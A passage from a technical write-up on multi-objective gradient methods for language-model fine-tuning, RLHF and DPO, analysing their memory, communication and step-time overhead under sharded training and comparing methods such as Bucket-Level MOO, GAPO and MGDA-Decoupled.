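- Stage 2 also splits the gradients. The backward pass produces them layer by layer, and whenever a group of them (a bucket) is ready, the GPUs sum it. The GPU responsible for those parameters keeps the sum, and the others free the memory.
- Stage 3 also splits the parameters. GPUs receive each layer's parameters just before they need them and discard them after use.

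FSDP, or fully sharded data parallel, is PyTorch's counterpart to stage 3.

The ZeRO stage determines how much memory an extra objective adds on each GPU. The table gives the memory per GPU, in gigabytes, for parameters, gradients and optimiser state when a model with 7.5 billion parameters is trained on 64 GPUs. The figures for one objective are from Rajbhandari and colleagues. The figures for more objectives add 2 bytes per parameter for each extra gradient, split across GPUs at the stages where ZeRO splits the ordinary gradient.

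| | One objective | Four objectives | Eight objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 120 | 165 | 225 |
| Stage 1 | 31.4 | 76.4 | 136.4 |
| Stage 2 | 16.6 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| Stage 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

With stage 2 or 3, each further objective takes 0.23 GB per GPU instead of 15 GB. The 64 GPUs together still store 15 GB for each objective, so the saving depends on having many GPUs. Under stage 3 on eight GPUs, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB per GPU, and each further gradient adds 17.5 GB per GPU.

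Sharding reduces the memory each device needs, but each objective's gradient must still be summed across devices separately. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the standard communication volumes. A reduce-scatter sums a vector across $N$ devices and leaves one slice of the result on each, and every device sends $(N-1)/N$ of the vector's size. An all-gather, which collects the slices into a full vector on every device, sends the same amount, and an all-reduce does both. For large $N$, an ordinary stage 2 step moves about $2P$ numbers per device: $P$ to sum the gradients and $P$ to distribute the new parameters. With $K$ objectives spread over all the devices, the total is $(K+1)P$, which is 2.5 times as much for four objectives.

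Stage 3 raises the communication in an ordinary step to $3P$, because the GPUs gather the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. When the objectives share data, the GPUs gather the parameters again and sum another gradient for each additional backward pass. The total for $K$ objectives is therefore $(2K+1)P$, which for four objectives is three times that of an ordinary step.

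Gradient accumulation also changes this comparison. An ordinary stage 2 run discards the unsummed gradients, so it has to sum them across GPUs after every micro-batch, and with $K$ micro-batches it already moves $(K+1)P$ numbers. A multi-gradient method with separate data for each objective could devote each micro-batch to one objective, spread over all the GPUs, and would need no further sums. The only extra requirement would be for each GPU to store $K$ slices instead of adding them into one.

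### Bucket-Level MOO

Standard ZeRO and FSDP don't keep the objectives apart. If each GPU processes a different language, the sum across GPUs mixes the languages, and no later calculation can separate them again. Bucket-Level MOO (for multi-objective optimisation), the method that Hoang and colleagues use for multilingual fine-tuning, intervenes just before this sum. It assigns one language to each GPU under ZeRO stage 2, and a training step runs as follows:

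1. Each GPU runs a forward pass on examples in its own language and begins the backward pass.
2. When a bucket of gradients is ready, by default 500 million numbers, the GPUs take turns sending their version of it to all the others.
3. Each GPU computes the inner product of the incoming bucket with its own. The next one to arrive overwrites it, so a single buffer is enough for any number of languages.
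4. The GPUs exchange these inner products, which gives all of them the same Gram matrix for the bucket. Each one solves the same small problem for the weights, using MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad. For PCGrad, they share a random seed so that they project in the same order.
5. Each GPU multiplies its bucket by its language's weight. The ordinary ZeRO sum then produces the merged direction, and each GPU keeps only its own part.
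6. The GPUs free the buffer and go on to the next bucket. After the last one, the optimiser updates the parameters.

For comparison, Hoang and colleagues ran a global version that treats the whole model as one bucket and computes one set of weights for it. They measured peak memory per GPU on eight H200s, in binary gigabytes (each about 7% larger than the gigabytes used above).

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Bucket-Level MOO | Global version |
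|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.3 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5 | 61.3 | 85.9 |

Bucket-Level MOO uses 29% less memory than the global version on both models and little more than ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-4B, Bucket-Level MOO and ordinary fine-tuning both had 25.97 GB in active use at their peak, and the small gap between them is memory that PyTorch reserved but didn't use. Bucket size has little effect on peak memory, which stayed between 60.7 and 61.7 GB for Qwen3-8B with buckets of 100 million to a billion numbers.

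The global version also receives the gradients one at a time, which already saves memory. A simpler implementation would hold all eight full gradients on every GPU. For Qwen3-8B, they would take about 128 GB, which wouldn't fit in an H200's 141 GB alongside everything else. The 29% figure therefore understates the memory saved compared with that implementation.

The method doesn't reduce communication. With eight languages and an eight-billion-parameter model, each GPU receives seven gradients of 16 GB per step, about 112 GB, on top of the ordinary traffic. Hoang and colleagues report 0.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on eight H200s, 0.7 hours with CAGrad and 0.8 with MGDA or PCGrad. They trained on 13,040 examples for three epochs in batches of 128, or about 300 steps, so these methods add roughly one to two seconds to a step that ordinarily takes about seven. Because the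 reported times are rounded to a tenth of an hour, the true increase for MGDA could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

The added transfers don't grow with the number of tokens, so larger batches would reduce their share of the time. A slower network would increase it. At 50 GB per second, a plausible speed between separate machines, receiving 112 GB takes more than two seconds.

### Do global methods need the full gradients?

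Hoang and colleagues argue that, because ZeRO and FSDP shard the gradients, conventional multi-gradient methods have to hold every objective's full, unsummed gradient until they form the update. This is true of a straightforward implementation, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Let $g_i^{(r)}$ now be the slice of objective $i$'s gradient that belongs to GPU $r$. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so

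$$g_i^\top g_j = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \big(g_i^{(r)}\big)^\top g_j^{(r)} .$$

Each GPU can compute a $K$ by $K$ table of inner products from its own slices of the gradients. The GPUs then add up their tables, exchanging only $K^2$ numbers each, or 64 for eight objectives. All of them now have the exact Gram matrix for the whole model and can solve for the same weights. Each GPU merges its own slices using these weights and passes the result to its part of the optimiser. If the sums across devices run bucket by bucket, no GPU has to hold a full gradient.

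The GPUs must finish summing each objective's gradient across devices before they compute these tables, so all $K$ sums are still needed. Each GPU also still stores $K$ slices, which take up $2PK/N$ bytes.

With one language per GPU, each GPU already holds the complete gradient for its language. It could split that gradient into slices and send each one to the GPU responsible for those parameters. For an eight-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, each GPU would send and receive about 14 GB, as in an ordinary reduce-scatter, instead of receiving 112 GB. It would then hold eight 2 GB slices, or 16 GB in total. The global version that Hoang and colleagues measured needed about 27 GB more per GPU than ordinary fine-tuning.

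Bucket-Level MOO could use the same exchange within each bucket, which would keep its memory use low and cut the added traffic. These figures come from counting bytes, though, and an implementation might not reach the network's full speed.

Solving per bucket would still use less memory than the sharded global method, roughly 1 GB against 16 GB per GPU in this example. The gap narrows with more GPUs, since eight gradients spread over 64 GPUs take only 2 GB on each. Gradient accumulation also narrows it, because no bucket is complete until the last micro-batch, and each GPU must store its language's whole accumulated gradient, another 16 GB, through the step. Hoang and colleagues used one micro-batch per step in their experiments, so they didn't need this extra memory.

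### What solving per bucket changes

Bucket-Level MOO gives each bucket its own weights, so its update is generally not the gradient of any single weighted loss. Whether gradients conflict can also differ between a bucket and the whole model. The gradients $(2, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ have an inner product of 7 and don't conflict, so PCGrad leaves them unchanged and returns their sum, $(1, 6)$. If each coordinate is its own bucket, the entries 2 and $-1$ conflict, PCGrad reduces both to zero, and the update becomes $(0, 6)$.

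If MGDA computes its weights separately for each bucket, a small plain gradient step still improves every objective unless the update is zero, because the inner products between the update and each objective's gradient add up across buckets. The update is never longer than the global one, because each bucket's weights make its own part as short as possible. It can also be zero where the global update isn't.

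Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, studied this problem before Bucket-Level MOO existed. They give an example with two parameters:

$$f_1 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2, \qquad f_2 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_2^2 .$$

The only Pareto stationary point is $(0, 0)$, where both losses are zero. At $(1, 1)$ the gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. MGDA on the whole model returns their average, $(1, 1)$, and a step against it reduces both losses. MGDA on each parameter separately combines the entries 2 and 0 for $w_1$, puts all the weight on the 0, and leaves $w_1$ unchanged. The same happens for $w_2$. Training can therefore stop at any point on the diagonal $w_1 = w_2$, even though both losses could still fall.

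Splitting the parameters can also help. In another of their examples, the losses are $w_0^2 + w_1^2$, $w_0^2 + w_2^2$ and $w_0^2 + w_3^2$. Only the origin is Pareto optimal. But the gradient of the first loss is zero wherever $w_0 = w_1 = 0$, so every such point is Pareto stationary, and MGDA can stop there with $w_2$ and $w_3$ far from zero. Solving for each parameter separately avoids this, because the first loss doesn't depend on $w_2$ or $w_3$ and so doesn't affect their updates.

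Hu and Yu therefore choose the blocks based on which objectives depend on which parameters. They draw a graph with a line from each objective to each parameter it depends on, merge any parameters that lie on a common cycle, and repeat until no cycles remain. A point is refined Pareto stationary if, in every resulting block, some weighted average of the gradients of the objectives that depend on that block is zero. This condition is stricter than Pareto stationarity, but every Pareto optimal point still meets it, so it excludes only points that are not Pareto optimal.

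This doesn't justify the buckets in a language model. When every objective depends on every parameter, the procedure merges everything into one block, and refined Pareto stationarity is the same as ordinary Pareto stationarity. Buckets follow the order in which the backward pass produces gradients, not the structure of the objectives. So Hoang and colleagues prove only that every Pareto stationary point is also stationary bucket by bucket, and the reverse doesn't hold in general.

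The extra stopping points affect MGDA more than CAGrad. For $c < 1$, Hoang and colleagues prove that bucket-level CAGrad's update is zero only where the gradient of the average loss is zero, as for the global version. They prove nothing comparable for PCGrad. Their proofs assume exact gradients and plain gradient descent, but their experiments use mini-batches and AdamW.

In those experiments, the choice of buckets made little difference. Hoang and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the Qwen models with the undivided version, using all three rules. On Qwen3-4B, the divided versions scored 0.3 points higher on average for the languages in the training data and 0.5 higher for other languages. On Qwen3-8B, they scored 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower, respectively. A fine-tuning run of about 300 steps probably ends well before the gradients balance out, so it may not come near the extra stopping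 points, though a longer run could.

### Accuracy after multilingual fine-tuning

Hoang and colleagues compare Bucket-Level MOO with ordinary fine-tuning and with a balanced version of it that adds the losses with equal weights and represents every language equally at each step. The balanced version is the fairer baseline because Bucket-Level MOO also balances the languages. One experiment trains on instructions and reasoning problems in eight languages, and another on translation between English and four Asian languages. The table shows the results for MGDA, with the average benchmark score over the eight languages on the left and the average score for translation into English on the right.

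| Model | Ordinary | Balanced | MGDA | Ordinary (translation) | Balanced (translation) | MGDA (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 |

On the eight-language benchmarks, MGDA scores 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than fine-tuning on balanced data. For the two Llama models, balancing the data accounts for about half of the improvement and requires no per-objective gradients. CAGrad and PCGrad give similar scores, and none of the three rules is best on every model.

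Balancing has almost no effect on translation into English, where MGDA gains 3.1 to 4.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. For translation out of English, the best of the three rules gains 0.9 to 1.6 points.

For Qwen3-4B, much of MGDA's benefit on the eight-language benchmarks comes from avoiding the drop caused by ordinary fine-tuning. MGDA left the model's score at about 63.4, where it was before fine-tuning. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have done the same without separate gradients. That explanation doesn't fit the translation results as well, because MGDA raised the same model's score from 81.5 to 84.2, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 79.9.

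## Why the overhead differs between RLHF and supervised training

In supervised training, the forward and backward passes that update the model take nearly all of the time. A step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also includes generating the text the model learns from and scoring it with other models. Multi-gradient methods add backward passes but leave generation and scoring unchanged, so the same extra passes lengthen an RLHF step by a smaller fraction than a supervised step.

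### One step of RLHF

Many RLHF systems use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far a single batch of responses can move the model. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, the paper behind the verl training library, divide a PPO step into three stages:

1. Generation. The model in training, known as the policy or actor, writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time. Each response is a rollout.
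2. Preparation. A reward model reads each response in a single forward pass and gives it a score. A frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, also runs forward, so that training can penalise the policy for drifting away from it. Another model, the critic, predicts the reward still to come at each token. Comparing rewards with these predictions gives each token an advantage, which measures how much better it turned out than expected.
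3. Update. The policy runs forward and backward over the responses. Its loss raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The critic trains on the same responses.

Other algorithms change some of these parts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, has no critic and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

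With $K$ objectives there are usually $K$ reward models, and all of them score the same rollouts. Scalarisation adds the $K$ rewards together and computes one advantage per token. A multi-gradient method keeps them apart and computes $K$ advantages per token, which give $K$ losses for the policy. The losses share the rollouts, the reference model's output and the policy's forward pass. Only the policy's backward pass has to run once per objective. (PAMA, which takes its weights from the advantages, avoids even that.)

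PPO also needs a prediction of each reward. One critic with $K$ outputs can make all of these predictions with little extra compute. Separate critics would need much more, but that extra compute comes from keeping the advantages separate, not from computing separate policy gradients.

Scoring takes longer with more reward models, however the method combines them. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports that a step on eight A800 GPUs took 121.6 seconds with random rewards and 131.6 seconds with a learned reward model. Running four such models one after another would add about 40 seconds, and scalarisation would take the same extra time because it also needs all four.

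Suppose every model has $P$ parameters and the batch has $n$ tokens. By the same count as before, generation takes about $2Pn$ operations, and so does each forward pass of a reward model, the reference model or the critic. Updating the policy takes $6Pn$, and so does updating the critic. A PPO step with three reward models therefore takes $24Pn$. Computing three separate policy gradients raises this to $32Pn$, an increase of a third.

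By this count, generation is only a twelfth of the step with scalarisation, but it often takes half of the step's time or more. To generate the next token of each response, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. The update processes all the tokens of a finished response together, which uses the GPU far more efficiently. Measured times are therefore a better guide to the overhead than operation counts.

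### The step-time formula

Let $f$ be the share of an ordinary step's time that the policy update takes, and let $R$ be the factor by which a multi-gradient method lengthens that update. The rest of the step takes the same time as before, so the whole step grows by the factor

$$(1 - f) + fR = 1 + f(R - 1) .$$

For three objectives on shared data, the operation count gave $R = 2.33$. An RLHF step then takes 1.40 times as long if the update is 30% of the step ($f = 0.3$), and 1.13 times as long if it is 10% ($f = 0.1$). In supervised training on shared data, the update is the whole step ($f = 1$), so each step takes 2.33 times as long. With eight objectives, $R$ is 5.67, and an RLHF step takes 2.40 times as long at $f = 0.3$ and 1.47 times as long at $f = 0.1$.

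The extra gradients take the same amount of memory however small $f$ is. With four objectives and a policy of seven billion parameters, training needs three more 16-bit gradients, or 42 GB before sharding, even if the update takes only a few per cent of the time. In RLHF with a critic, a reference model and four reward models of the same size as the policy, the parameters, gradients and optimiser states take 294 GB, compared with 112 GB for supervised training of the policy alone. The extra gradients add 14% to the RLHF total, but the GPUs that train the policy must hold all of them.

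Those GPUs may have spare memory during the update. In verl, generation and training often take turns on the same GPUs. The generation engine keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *CTRL* (2026) notes that verl releases this cache while the update runs. The extra gradients could use that space, as long as the program frees them before the next rollouts begin. *CTRL* proposes running the generation and training engines at the same time on every GPU, in which case the gradients and the cache would have to share memory.

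### Measured shares of the step

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how long each stage of PPO took for Llama 2 models of four sizes, with 1,024 prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the run took 471 seconds on 16 GPUs: 263 for generation, 33 for scoring and related forward passes, 171 for training, and 4 for copying the new weights to the generation engine. Training took 36% of the time for this model and between 29% and 40% across the four sizes.

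They also timed DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system, which took 855 seconds with the same model size, including 590 for generation and 126 (15%) for training. Three objectives would lengthen the run by about 20% on DeepSpeed-Chat and 48% on OpenRLHF, although OpenRLHF would still finish sooner, at about 699 seconds against 1,023. Faster generation increases a multi-gradient method's overhead as a percentage of the run, but not in seconds.

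The training times include the critic. OpenRLHF gives the policy and the critic equal numbers of separate GPUs, so if the two train simultaneously, updating the policy takes about as long as the whole training stage. If they train one after the other on the same GPUs, as in some other systems, updating the policy takes only about half of the stage. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which generation and policy training together take 58.9% of the time, but they don't give separate figures for the two.

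More recent measurements mostly concern models that learn to reason with long responses. In *CTRL*'s running example, verl spends 39% of each step on training and 5% on switching the weights between the two engines. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) trains Qwen3-32B with GRPO on a synchronous version of the AReaL system, with prompt and response lengths taken from real user traffic. Rollouts took 49% of the time over the first 60 steps, and 58% with longer responses that imitated extended reasoning.

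*Seer* (2025) reports that rollouts took 63 to 87% of the time in three production workloads. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports the highest figures. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 or more, they took over 95%.

In most of these cases, the rollout share gives only an upper limit on $f$, because scoring and copying weights take some of the remaining time. The table applies the formula to three objectives with $R = 2.33$.

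| Set-up | Rollout share | Update share $f$ | Step-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B on OpenRLHF | 56% | 36% | 1.48 |
| Llama 2 70B on OpenRLHF | 50% | 40% | 1.53 |
| verl, running example | at most 56% | 39% | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-32B on AReaL | 49% | at most 51% | at most 1.68 |
| Qwen3-32B on AReaL, longer responses | 58% | at most 42% | at most 1.56 |
| Production workload, lowest rollout share | 63% | at most 37% | at most 1.49 |
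| Production workload, highest rollout share | 87% | at most 13% | at most 1.17 |
| Mathematics model, 16,000-token limit | 91% | at most 9% | at most 1.12 |
| Limits of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | under 5% | under 1.07 |

Generation's share of training depends on more than the algorithm. Hu and colleagues also report a separate profile in which generation takes 80% of the time for the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 56% in their stage timings. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at 70% of computational resources with a 16,000-token limit, well below the 84 and 91% in *History Rhymes*. Response lengths can vary under the same limit, and the systems also differ in hardware and generation software. None of these measurements comes from training with a multi-gradient method, so the overhead ratios are predictions.

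### Long responses and repeated epochs

Update time is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens, while a synchronous rollout stage lasts until the longest response is complete. As shorter responses finish, each read of the weights produces tokens for fewer responses, so the GPUs do less useful work. In one *Seer* workload, a few extremely long responses accounted for nearly half of the rollout time. Such outliers can therefore lower $f$ more than a general increase in length.

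Adding GPUs can also lower the overhead. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, notes that more GPUs shorten the training stage but do little to speed up the longest responses, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose rollouts take 60 seconds and the update takes 40. If doubling the GPUs halves the update time but leaves the rollout time unchanged, the update's share of the total time, $f$, falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the ratio for three objectives falls from 1.53 to 1.33.

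PPO can also pass over the same rollouts several times before it generates new ones. Each pass is an epoch. If one epoch of updates takes time $U$ and the rest of the step takes $G$, then with $E$ epochs

$$f = \frac{EU}{G + EU} .$$

If $f = 0.3$ with one epoch, it rises to 0.46 with two and 0.63 with four. The ratios for three objectives are then 1.40, 1.62 and 1.84. Repeated epochs run more backward passes on each set of rollouts, which brings the overhead of RLHF closer to that of supervised training. The timings from Sheng and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues all use a single epoch, so they understate $f$ for runs with more epochs.

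An epoch may contain several updates. Sheng and colleagues, for example, split each batch into eight parts and update the model after each one. The extra updates don't add arithmetic to the backward passes, because every token still passes through the model once per epoch for each objective. But a multi-gradient method has to compute a Gram matrix and sum $K$ gradients across devices at each update.

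### Overlapping generation with training

The formula assumes that generation and training take turns. Asynchronous systems run them at the same time, often on separate groups of GPUs. Training then doesn't have to wait for every rollout to finish, but some of the responses it uses come from older versions of the policy (*DORA*, 2026).

If rollouts take $G$ seconds on their own GPUs and the update takes $U$ seconds on the others, the slower group sets the pace. Ignoring the time to copy weights, the step-time ratio becomes

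$$\frac{\max(G,\, RU)}{\max(G,\, U)} .$$

Suppose rollouts take 60 seconds and overlap with an update of 20 seconds. With $R = 2.33$, the update grows to 47 seconds, but the step still takes 60, so the extra backward passes add no time. If the update already takes 60 seconds, the step grows to 140. That is the full factor of 2.33, because the rollouts no longer dilute the overhead as they would without overlap.

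A well-tuned system is probably near the second case, since its designers try not to leave either group idle. They could respond to a slower update by moving GPUs from generation to training. If both kinds of work divided perfectly among the GPUs, the best achievable ratio would again be $1 + f(R - 1)$, where $f$ is now the update's share of total GPU time rather than elapsed time.

Real systems can only move whole GPUs between generation and training. Suppose four GPUs are split evenly between the two, and both groups take the same time. For three objectives, the formula gives a ratio of 1.67. Leaving the split unchanged gives 2.33, and moving one GPU to training gives 2, because the single GPU left for generation takes twice as long. *CTRL* measured a related loss in single-objective training. Four H100s were active 83% of the time with a two-and-two split, compared with 96% when both engines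 ran on every GPU.

Memory can also affect the speed of each group. *LlamaRL* (2025) argues that an asynchronous system can always be faster than a synchronous one on the same hardware, assuming larger batches take less time per example. The buffers for extra gradients leave less memory for a large batch, so $R$ may be higher than an estimate based on the operation count.

The speed-up from asynchronous training isn't enough to determine $f$. Perfectly overlapping two stages can at most halve the step time, but *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) reports speed-ups above two because its system also avoids waiting for the slowest response in each batch. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, the average step time fell from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. If overlap alone explained this drop, the shorter stage would have taken about 46 minutes. But the synchronous version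 also waited for the slow program runs that produced the rewards, so the update may have taken much less.

Some systems overlap generation with scoring instead. *OPPO* (2025) passes tokens to the reward model while the policy is still generating and postpones very slow responses to later steps, which makes PPO up to 2.8 times faster. Suppose a step takes 100 seconds, 20 of them for the update, and overlapping shortens the step to 36 seconds without changing the update. The extra backward passes for three objectives add 27 seconds in both cases, so the ratio rises from 1.27 to about 1.74.

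### Supervised and preference training

Supervised training has no rollouts, so any extra gradient computation is a larger share of the total than in RLHF. But when each objective has its own data, $R$ is 1 and only the memory for the gradients grows. The same can happen in RLHF when objectives have different prompts, for example if one reward applies only to mathematics problems and another only to requests for advice.

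DPO trains on pairs of responses that already exist, so it involves no generation, reward model or critic. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

be the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to it. The loss that Vári-Kakas and colleagues use for objective $i$ is then

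$$L_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(b\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big] .$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, and the average is over the pairs for that objective. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, and $b$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. The only work outside the update is the reference model's forward pass, which takes a quarter of the operations in an ordinary step. The step can skip this pass if the program has stored the reference model's outputs in advance.

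For three objectives with activations kept in memory, the operation count gives:

| Training | $f$ | $R$ | Step-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised or DPO, separate data | any | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised, shared data | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| DPO, shared pairs, stored reference outputs | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| DPO, shared pairs, reference model runs each step | 0.75 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| RLHF, shared rollouts, moderate responses | 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.40 |
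| RLHF, shared rollouts, very long responses | 0.05 | 2.33 | 1.07 |

### GAPO: MGDA in RLHF

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of MGDA to PPO. The method, GAPO, trains Mistral-7B to be both helpful and harmless. Two models based on LLaMA-7B score each response, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

MGDA tends to favour the objective with the smallest gradient, which may be the one that needs the least improvement. GAPO therefore rescales the gradients before it solves the min-norm problem:

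$$\min_w \Big\| \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p} \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

With $p = 1$, all the rescaled gradients have the same length. When every weight is positive, a small step then improves each objective in proportion to the original length of its gradient, whereas under MGDA all objectives improve at the same rate. For the earlier gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$, objective 2 improves about three times as fast as objective 1. The variant P-GAPO skips the min-norm problem and adds the rescaled gradients using weights the user chooses, so it needs only the length of each gradient, not the inner products.

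Li and colleagues compute these quantities from the gradients of the policy's last layer, because storing full gradients of $m$ objectives for $n$ parameters takes space proportional to $mn$. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so a program can stop each objective's pass there and then run one full backward pass from the weighted loss. If the last layer means one of Mistral-7B's 32 transformer blocks, it holds about 3% of the parameters, and two short passes add roughly 4% to the operations in the update.

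Using only the last layer's gradients saves computation but weakens GAPO's guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that GAPO's direction improves every objective unless the point is Pareto stationary, but their proof uses the gradients of all the parameters. As with a single bucket, two objectives' gradients can agree in the last layer but conflict over the whole model.

Full gradients may have been feasible. The run used activation recomputation, for which the operation count gives $R = 1.75$ with two objectives. If the update took 20 to 40% of the step, full gradients would have lengthened the step by 15 to 30%. They would also have required one more 16-bit gradient of about 14 GB, which sharding could spread across GPUs. Li and colleagues don't report the type of GPU, the time per step or the memory used, so the actual overhead of full gradients and the savings from the last-layer version are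 unknown.

On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. A baseline that adjusts the reward weights without computing per-objective gradients scored 6.93 and 6.08. Rescaling therefore made more difference than MGDA alone. The reward models that guided training also produced these scores, which could favour a method that exploits the models' errors. However, GPT-4o also rated GAPO's responses well on separate prompts. When the user strongly preferred one objective, ordinary scalarisation did slightly better than P-GAPO.

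### MGDA-Decoupled: MGDA in DPO

Vári-Kakas and colleagues avoid rollouts by using DPO, and compute gradients for all the parameters. They train Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a single B200 GPU. At each step, they use a minibatch for each of the four objectives from UltraFeedback, and they repeat examples from the smaller datasets where necessary.

Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss before it solves the min-norm problem, but applies the resulting weights to the original gradients:

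$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Big\| \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{L_i} \Big\| , \qquad d = \sum_i w^*_i g_i .$$

The weights satisfy the same conditions as in MGDA. An objective with a large remaining loss and a small gradient gets more weight, because $L_i / \|g_i\|$ roughly estimates the distance to that objective's minimum if the lowest possible loss is near zero.

Because the two calculations use different gradients, $d$ may not improve every objective. With the earlier gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$ and losses of 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.51 and 0.49. The direction is then $(-0.95, 0.49)$, which makes objective 1 worse. GAPO avoids this problem by applying its weights to the rescaled gradients. MGDA-Decoupled may differ little from MGDA in DPO, where every loss starts at $\log 2$ because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The two methods take almost the same direction while the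 losses remain nearly equal.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues report that computing the Gram matrix took negligible time compared with the forward and backward passes, as expected from the operation count for four objectives. They give no step times or memory measurements. Assuming the usual 16-bit gradients and 32-bit optimiser states, the larger model needs about 57 GB with four gradients instead of 42 GB with one, plus 5 GB for the reference model in either case. A B200 has roughly 180 GB, so this experiment didn't need sharding or a substitute for the full gradients.

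Their four datasets contain many of the same pairs, so an implementation could save computation by sharing forward passes. If two objectives rank the responses in a pair in opposite orders, their losses still depend on the same probabilities, with the sign of the difference reversed. One forward pass of the policy and one of the reference model could serve all four losses. For pairs that appear in every dataset, this would reduce the count from $32Pn$ to $20Pn$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in one objective's minibatch. However, the four gradient estimates would no longer come from independent samples, which would change the noise in the Gram matrix.

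MGDA-Decoupled scored only slightly higher than equal weighting when GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the highest-rated responses in UltraFeedback. For Gemma, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses was 13.8 before training, 14.8 with equal weighting and 16.0 with MGDA-Decoupled. GroupDRO, which raises the weights of objectives with high losses without comparing gradients, reached 15.3. For Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled scored 0.7 points higher than equal weighting. The significance tests compare each method with the original model, not with equal weighting. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the objectives overlap too much to conflict often, and that the pull towards the reference model makes their gradients more alike.

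A multi-gradient method could also offset some of its overhead by needing fewer steps. On a two-parameter toy problem, MGDA-Decoupled came close to the shared minimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weighting, while plain MGDA stalled. Every method trained for one epoch in the language-model experiments, so they don't show whether MGDA-Decoupled would also need fewer steps there.

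## Choosing weights from gradients of a shared representation

MGDA needs the $K$ full gradients only to find its weights. Sener and Koltun proposed MGDA-UB (for "upper bound"), which finds the weights with less computation by stopping backpropagation partway through the network.

### Deriving the bound

MGDA-UB assumes a network made of an encoder and a separate head for each objective. The encoder, with parameters $\theta$, turns the examples in a batch into a representation $Z$, a vector that holds the encoder's output for every example. Each head, usually a small network, takes $Z$ as input and makes one kind of prediction. The encoder's parameters affect the losses only through $Z$.

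Let $q_i = \nabla_Z L_i$ be the gradient of loss $i$ with respect to the representation. Let $J = \partial Z / \partial \theta$ be the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of $Z$ changes with each parameter. It has one row per entry of $Z$ and one column per parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters is

$$g_i = J^\top q_i .$$

$J$ is the same for every objective, so it factors out of any weighted sum:

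$$\sum_i w_i g_i = J^\top \sum_i w_i q_i .$$

Multiplying a vector by $J^\top$ lengthens it by at most a factor $\|J\|$, the norm of the Jacobian. Therefore

$$\Big\| \sum_i w_i g_i \Big\|^2 \le \|J\|^2\, \Big\| \sum_i w_i q_i \Big\|^2 .$$

MGDA minimises the left-hand side. On the right, $\|J\|^2$ doesn't depend on the weights, so dropping it doesn't change which weights give the minimum. MGDA-UB solves what remains:

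$$\min_w \Big\| \sum_i w_i q_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

This is the min-norm problem with $q_i$ in place of $g_i$, and the same solver works. A training step has four parts:

1. The encoder runs forward once and produces $Z$.
2. Each head runs forward and then backward as far as $Z$. This gives $q_i$ and the gradient of the head's own parameters.
3. The program computes the Gram matrix of the $q_i$ and solves for the weights.
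4. A single backward pass through the encoder starts from $\sum_i w_i q_i$.

Scalarisation also has to run the encoder and every head forward and backward, so the only extra work is in part 3.
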